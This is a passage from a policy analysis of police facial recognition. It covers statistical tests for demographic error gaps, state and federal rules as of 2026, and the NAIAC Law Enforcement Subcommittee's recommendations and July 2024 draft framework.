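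Microsoft publicly praised the Warrant Act. It also funded the Brookings initiative that published Ray's paper, and Amazon gave Brookings general support. Brookings discloses this funding at the end of the paper and says no donation influenced the findings. The paper shows little sign of favoritism, since Ray criticizes Amazon's product by name and proposes a pause that could have reduced both companies' sales.

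### Testing whether errors are equal

Ray wants companies to produce "significant results in line with academic standards" showing that their algorithms "predict similarly" for different groups. This is less strict than it sounds, because a company could meet the usual standard of significance by running a small test.

Suppose a vendor runs 100 searches for each of two groups and gets one false match in the first and three in the second. The second group's error rate is three times as high, but with only four false matches in all, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 62% of the time if the true rates were equal (Fisher's exact test). The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 2 percentage points in the second group's favor to 6 points against it. The vendor could truthfully report no significant difference, but the test is too small to show that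 the groups face similar risks.

At the same rates, 1,000 searches per group would produce 10 false matches in one group and 30 in the other, which is a clearly significant difference (*p* is about 0.001). But with a million searches per group, even rates of 1% and 1.05% would differ significantly, although that gap hardly matters in practice.

A better rule would set the largest acceptable gap in advance and require the vendor to show that the true gap is smaller, which statisticians call an equivalence test. If both true rates were 1% and the limit were half a percentage point, the vendor would need about 6,800 searches per group for an 80% chance of passing. Ray may have meant something like this, since he asks companies to show similarity, but he doesn't set a limit.

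The later Brookings Institution proposal does set a limit. It would require NIST testing before police use and, borrowing the 80% rule from employment law, allow accuracy to differ between groups by no more than 20%. In the example above, accuracy of 99% for one group and 97% for the other would easily pass, but the error rates of 1% and 3% would fail because one is three times the other. The proposal refers to both accuracy and error rates, so it would need to specify which the limit applies to.

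### Rules without a moratorium

Opponents of a pause think that better software and stricter police procedure can control the risk. *Questions about Facial Recognition*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes the fullest case. The most accurate algorithms in the NIST tests had the smallest group differences, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) found that the light reflected by a person's skin predicted accuracy better than race did, so better cameras should help. CSIS also wants trained analysts to reject poor probe images and investigators to find other evidence before making an arrest.

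The Security Industry Association (2020) pointed out that only four of 116 algorithms tested on mugshots had a false match rate above 1% for any demographic group. But that rate applies to each comparison, so at 1%, a search of a million faces would produce about 10,000 false matches. Search systems therefore need a far stricter standard.

CSIS compared three reported false arrests involving facial recognition with the roughly 10 million arrests made in the United States each year. That comparison is weak, because most arrests involve no facial recognition and nobody knows how many errors go unreported. It would be more useful to compare false arrests with the number of arrests that followed a facial recognition search. CSIS argues more convincingly that human identification also fails, and that thousands of false arrests happen without any software.

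Corroborating a match is harder than it sounds, however. In one of the three cases, Detroit police searched with a very poor image of a thief, and the software returned Robert Williams as a possible match. A contractor who had seen only the grainy footage then picked him out of a lineup. The software had selected Williams because he resembled the man in the footage, so a witness comparing him with the same footage added almost no new evidence. Useful corroboration would have to come from evidence other than his face, such as his phone's location or stolen goods in his possession.

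CSIS and Ray both want transparency, privacy protections and rules on the storage and use of data, but they disagree about what police should do before those rules exist. Ray would make departments wait. That seems the better default for arrests, although it would also delay searches that help find missing children or identify victims.

### Accuracy and police rules in 2026

In June 2020, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft announced that they would voluntarily stop selling facial recognition to police, IBM indefinitely and the other two temporarily (Fortune, 2020). Other companies kept selling it.

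Many commercial systems have become more accurate since then, but group differences persist. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) cites a 2023 study for DHS in which 99% of 158 systems produced higher similarity scores for lighter-skinned participants. Lower scores do not always mean more errors, since a score changes the outcome only if it crosses the threshold for a match. A 2025 study for the same department found differences in whether systems detected a face at all. In certain realistic conditions, some systems using older methods detected the faces of 99.7% of lighter-skinned people but only about 76% of darker-skinned people. CSIS had expected bias to disappear as the technology improved, but that has not yet happened across the systems in use.

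As of May 2026, the rules on police use of facial recognition depended heavily on the state. At least 18 states had considered bills on it within five years. Oregon and New Hampshire ban facial recognition with police body cameras. Colorado and Washington require a warrant or court order for some uses, such as continuous surveillance. They also require testing, training and accountability reports from government users, which covers much of what Ray asked for in his second and third questions.

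Federal practice is further from what Ray wanted. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has reportedly used a phone app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and search for their faces in a government system. According to the Congressional Research Service, ICE does not have to let people opt out and keeps each photograph for 15 years. A lawsuit in Minnesota claims that agents detained a US citizen after repeatedly trying to scan his face.

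Congress was still debating general rules. The pending Facial Recognition Act of 2025 would require police agencies that use the technology to undergo annual NIST tests for accuracy and bias. A 2025 House bill reproduced on Congress.wiki would require a court order, with some exceptions, to use facial recognition with a reference photo database, a type of search the 2019 Warrant Act did not restrict. Biometric Update's *US bill would require warrants for digital surveillance, biometric searches* describes a broader proposal from Representatives Thomas Massie and Lauren Boebert that would extend warrant requirements to license plate readers and commercial data as well as faces.

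## The federal subcommittee on police use of AI

Congress created the Law Enforcement Subcommittee in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, the same law that created NAIAC. Under section 5104(e), the subcommittee advises the president on bias, data security, how police should adopt AI, and the legal standards that protect privacy, civil rights and disability rights. Its members vote on a proposal and send it to the full committee, which usually edits it and votes again. A proposal that passes both votes goes to the president and the National AI Initiative Office. Neither has to act on it. FedScoop's *AI advisory committee wants law enforcement agencies to rethink use case inventory* points out that NAIAC's recommendations have no direct authority.

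### Members and scope

NAIAC's *National AI Advisory Committee* (2025) lists ten subcommittee members, all with terms from April 2023 to March 2026. They began work in August 2023. Jane Bambauer, a law professor at the University of Florida, chaired the group. The other academics were Farhang Heydari (law, Vanderbilt), Jennifer Eberhardt (psychology, Stanford) and Cynthia Rudin (computer science, Duke). Two members came from vendors. Anthony Bak was head of AI at Palantir, a data analysis company, and Benji Hutchinson was chief revenue officer of Rank One Computing, which makes facial recognition software. Armando Aguilar was an assistant chief of the Miami police, and Esha Bhandari was a deputy director of the ACLU's technology project. Amanda Ballantyne, from the AFL-CIO labor federation, also sat on the full committee. NAIAC lists Ray under his AIR post.

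The group's first product was NAIAC's *Year 1 Report & Roadmap*, published in February 2024. It defines law enforcement broadly enough to include bail, parole and immigration. It sorts AI by what police use it for, because they might use the same face search technology to find a trafficked child or to monitor a protest. The roadmap lists 14 legal and ethical issues, although it gives their number as 13. One is the harm from using AI too little, which could occur, for instance, if strict limits led detectives to go back to relying more on interrogations and eyewitnesses. Another part covers tools for supervising the police, including AI-generated virtual reality for officer training, which is close to what Ray's lab built.

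### Recommendations on disclosure

Since December 2020, federal agencies have had to publish inventories of how they use AI. The Justice Department's inventory for 2022 had one entry, an FBI system for analyzing crime tips. It left out facial recognition, which the FBI had used in investigations for almost a decade. Congress's auditors still found that the department had complied. The rules let agencies omit "sensitive" law enforcement uses, and the department decided for itself which uses were sensitive.

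In NAIAC's *Expand the AI Use Case Inventory* (2024), the subcommittee proposed a strong presumption of disclosure. Agencies could withhold only information that would substantially undermine an investigation or put someone at risk, and they would need written reasons and the approval of their chief AI officer. A second recommendation would narrow the exception for "common commercial products" such as word processors, an exception that agencies had also applied to license plate readers. A third would require federal police agencies to write a policy for each AI tool that affects people's rights or safety, covering who may use it, for what, and how they handle the data.

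The full committee approved all three on February 22, 2024. According to NAIAC's *Meeting Minutes* (2024), nobody voted against any of them, but the committee made two important edits. It replaced "external review" of secrecy claims with "oversight" to make clear that government officials would do the reviewing. It also decided that agencies need to publish a use policy only if the tool belongs in the public inventory, so an agency that successfully claimed the "sensitive" exception could keep both the tool and its use policy secret.

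The Justice Department had already started to provide some of the missing information. In the weeks before the vote, FedScoop reported, the FBI disclosed that it used Rekognition, the Amazon software that Ray had criticized in 2020.

In May 2024, NAIAC's *Require Public Summary Reporting on Use of High-Risk AI* recommended that law enforcement agencies publish each year how often they used a high-risk AI tool, for what purpose, what it cost (including grants and private donations), and when they used it for another agency. For facial recognition, they would count searches by type of offense, source of the image and role of the person searching. According to FedScoop, members had asked the Miami police how often they used the software in a year and were told "around 40". Bambauer thought that figure changed the impression that police were tracking everyone.

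A count like that is useful, but the recommended minimum contents don't include the number of wrong leads or the race of the people the searches identified. A department could truthfully report 40 searches without mentioning that two led to the arrest of the wrong person.

### Field tests and body-camera footage

The last product of 2024 was NAIAC's *Field Testing of Law Enforcement AI Tools* (2024). Federal guidance already called for real-world tests of high-risk AI but didn't give police agencies a standard way to run them. The paper makes three recommendations, described in FedScoop's *Law enforcement agencies need standardized AI field testing, presidential advisers say*. The White House budget office (OMB) would have federal police agencies use a checklist to describe the tool, set limits on its use, assess its impact and choose a test method and measures. Agencies would publish their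 test plans and results whether or not they adopted the tool. State and local police would get money and research help to run their own tests.

The rule on publishing results is probably the most valuable of these. If agencies publish only the tests of tools they buy, other departments won't learn which products failed. The checklist matters less than the method of testing, which the earlier roadmap discussed frankly. The best test is a randomized trial, like the one Washington ran with body-worn cameras. Many departments can't run one and would have to compare results before and after they introduce a tool. That evidence is weaker because staffing or crime may change at the same time.

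Ray had asked for something similar in 2020, but he wanted a moratorium on full-scale use in the meantime. The subcommittee's approach was to test each tool during a trial period. It also decided against an option that would have required state and local police to run field tests without giving them the resources to do so. The full committee passed the recommendations in July and unanimously passed the accompanying findings on September 4.

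On April 5 the subcommittee voted for another proposal, to encourage statewide repositories of body-camera footage that independent researchers could analyze for patterns in how officers treat the public. The proposal was on the full committee's agenda for May 2 (NAIAC 2024) and was still before it in July. Neither this proposal nor the July draft on facial recognition appears in NIST's *NAIAC* (2025), an archive list of the committee's published work as of January 21, 2025. Neither has the standing of the recommendations that the full committee approved.

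### The July 2024 facial recognition draft

NAIAC's *Discussing a Framework for the Responsible Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) is the subcommittee's discussion paper for the full committee. The subcommittee's members agreed that the technology can help police, that unconstrained use seriously threatens civil liberties, and that current law does not adequately address either. They wrote that they had not reached consensus on every major issue and could not have. Where they disagreed, they set out alternatives. NAIAC's *Draft Agenda* (2024) lists the paper for discussion on September 4, with no vote.

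The members first disagreed over who should approve police use of facial recognition. Option 1-A would have a department inform its local government and ask for feedback before acquiring a system. Option 1-C would require the local government's approval. Option 1-B would bar a department from using facial recognition, even if it had already started, until its state legislature passed a law authorizing it. That would amount to a moratorium in every state without such a law. Ray's 2020 proposal for consulting residents was closest to option 1-A, although his separate call for a moratorium was closer to option 1-B.

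The technical requirements caused less trouble. Police should buy facial recognition software only from a vendor that:

- shows high accuracy in NIST tests across the demographic groups in real-world use
- discloses enough for independent experts to assess the system
- explains what image quality it needs to keep error rates low
- provides continuing training, support and updates
- builds the system so that auditors can see who used it and why
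- follows good data security practice

The members did not define "high accuracy", so the first requirement has the same gap as Ray's 2020 proposal. They would also forbid police from substantially altering a probe image, or creating one from a sketch or with AI, unless NIST testing had validated the method. It isn't clear whether this ban covers submitting a photo of an actor who looks like the suspect, as New York police did.

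The members next considered which crimes justify a search. Option 8-A would allow a search for any offense for which police can make an arrest, which in many places includes petty theft. Option 8-B would limit searches to serious offenses. The draft offers one possible definition of these, taken from a law on foreign diplomats. That definition covers felonies, other crimes punishable by more than a year in prison, violent crimes, and drunk or reckless driving. Both options apply to single searches in an investigation. The members deferred discussion of mass surveillance and of tracking a person across places and times. They did discuss real-time searches for a suspect, and a majority thought the benefit of quick leads outweighed the extra risk. At least one member worried that urgency leads officers to misjudge or escalate.

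Several members strongly objected to using police booking photos, because a search of them can only point to someone police have arrested before. This objection was less predictable, since a civil libertarian might be expected to prefer booking photos to a company's collection of faces copied from the internet. A slight majority preferred private databases, which cover more people (option 14-A). The other options were to ban private databases (14-B) or to allow them only if the company met special security standards (14-C).

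The majority had a good point about fairness, since a larger database would spread false matches more evenly across the population, but it would also produce more of them unless police raised the match threshold. As a simpler fix for booking photos, the members proposed that police delete, at least once a year, the pictures of people who had been acquitted or whose charges had been dropped.

### How much a match should count

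To arrest someone, police need probable cause, meaning enough evidence for a reasonable person to believe the suspect committed the crime. Courts have never defined it as a percentage. The draft offers three views of what a facial recognition match should add to probable cause.

In a hypothetical case, a man robs a shop and a camera records his face. A facial recognition search returns a man named Cole as the top candidate. A witness outside, who saw the robber only from behind, describes a tall man with a limp, and Cole is tall and limps. Suppose 20,000 men in the area could have done it, and one in 50 of them is tall with a limp.

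Under option 10-A, police may use the match to decide whom to investigate, but they have to establish probable cause without it. On the description alone, which fits 400 men, Cole has a one in 400 chance of being the robber, so police can't arrest him. If the match leads them to other evidence, such as a record that places Cole's phone in the shop, that evidence counts in full.

Option 10-B treats the match like an anonymous tip. The match can't justify an arrest alone, but police can add it to the description, and a judge might find the two together sufficient. The comparison is awkward because a tip becomes more credible when police confirm details that only someone with inside knowledge would know, and a match contains no such details.

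Option 10-C gives the match no weight, as under option 10-A, unless independent field tests have shown consistent performance in similar conditions. Suppose such tests exist and the top candidate was the right person in 60 of 100 comparable searches. All 60 of the right men would fit an accurate description, but only about one of the 40 wrong men would be tall with a limp. The chance that Cole is the robber is then about 99%. Even so, the members who favored this option would use the match this way only if police had no other way to get more evidence.

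The calculation works only because the witness described something that the software did not use. If the witness had described a thin face and heavy eyebrows, most of the 40 wrong men would also fit, since the software picked them for looking like the robber. The chance would stay near 60%. The same problem arose in the Robert Williams case in Detroit, where a lineup added almost nothing to a bad match. The draft's two suggestions on lineups address this problem. One would ban a lineup based solely on a match, and the other would allow the lineup but require independent evidence before an arrest.

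Option 10-C seems the best of the three in principle, because it ties the weight of a match to how often such matches are right. In 2024, it would have worked much like option 10-A in practice. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights (2024) found no comprehensive data on how accurate facial recognition is when the Justice Department uses it in real-world law enforcement. Option 10-C would have given police who wanted their matches to count a strong reason to run the field tests the subcommittee was recommending.

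### Ray's recorded part

The subcommittee's published documents list Ray as a member, and NAIAC also lists him in a working group on officer training, which Hutchinson chaired. In April 2024 that group was considering a standard certification for people who examine facial recognition results, and ways to fund AI training for state and local police. Both topics suit Ray's background, but no published recommendation came from the group.

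A Duke University citation of the July draft, *Discussing a Framework for the Responsible Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (Bambauer, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024), lists Ray last of seven authors. The citation is a poor guide to who did the work, because it omits Aguilar, who led the working group preparing the facial recognition guidance that spring, while the draft itself credits all ten members. The draft refers to "some members" or "a slight majority" and never attributes a position to anyone by name, so it does not show whether Ray wanted state legislation or how much weight he would give a match. His 2020 paper does not settle this either, since he could have changed his mind in four years.

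NAIAC's *Meeting Minutes* (2024) record seven subcommittee votes on April 5, 2024, on the body-camera repositories, the annual usage reports and the field tests. All seven passed 6–0, and Ray, Bhandari and Rudin were absent for all of them. The usage report recommendation still credits all ten members with helping to prepare it, so that credit is weak evidence of what any one member contributed.

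Ray is also missing from the attendance list for February 22, but that was a meeting of the full committee, where subcommittee members had no vote. The minutes describe the February proposals as unanimously approved by the subcommittee but don't list who voted. No minutes have been found for the subcommittee's January 19 meeting or the full committee's May 2 meeting, and in January 2025 NAIAC was still promising summaries of its meetings on July 22, August 1 and September 4. Two meetings are too few to judge Ray's attendance, and members may do much of their work between meetings.

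### After 2024

On January 28, 2025, NAIAC was due to vote on a report advising the incoming Trump administration, according to its agenda (NAIAC, 2025). That April, OMB replaced the Biden administration's guidance on federal use of AI with two memoranda, M-25-21 on use and M-25-22 on purchasing. Several of the subcommittee's recommendations had relied on the old guidance's categories of "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI, which the new guidance merged into "high-impact" AI. The memoranda still require testing, and Police1, a news site for police, cites their requirements on testing and on monitoring vendors. Police on a 2025 panel covered by Police1 expected that there would still be no federal regulation and looked to the states instead.

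It is unclear whether the government adopted any of the recommendations. A similar rule in later guidance would not prove that it did, because OMB already required real-world testing before the subcommittee finished its checklist. The need for training remains. Of the agencies represented at an April 2026 roundtable held by the National Policing Institute (2026), 83% had formally deployed an AI tool, and 44% had given no staff AI-specific training. Agencies that send someone to a roundtable on AI are probably more interested in it than most, so the share without training may be higher elsewhere.

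The subcommittee appears to be dormant. NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, updated in July 2026, lists no scheduled meetings and gives members' names only on request, though NIST still accepts nominations to both the committee and the subcommittee. OECD's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* lists the subcommittee as inactive and its work as complete, but it deserves less weight than NIST's page because it wrongly gives 2024 as the starting year. Reviving the subcommittee would also require a working parent committee, and only four of the NAIAC members listed in January 2025 had terms running past April 2025.

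Ray's Brookings profile still lists him as serving on the subcommittee. His published term ended in March 2026, so unless the government has reappointed him, the profile is out of date.
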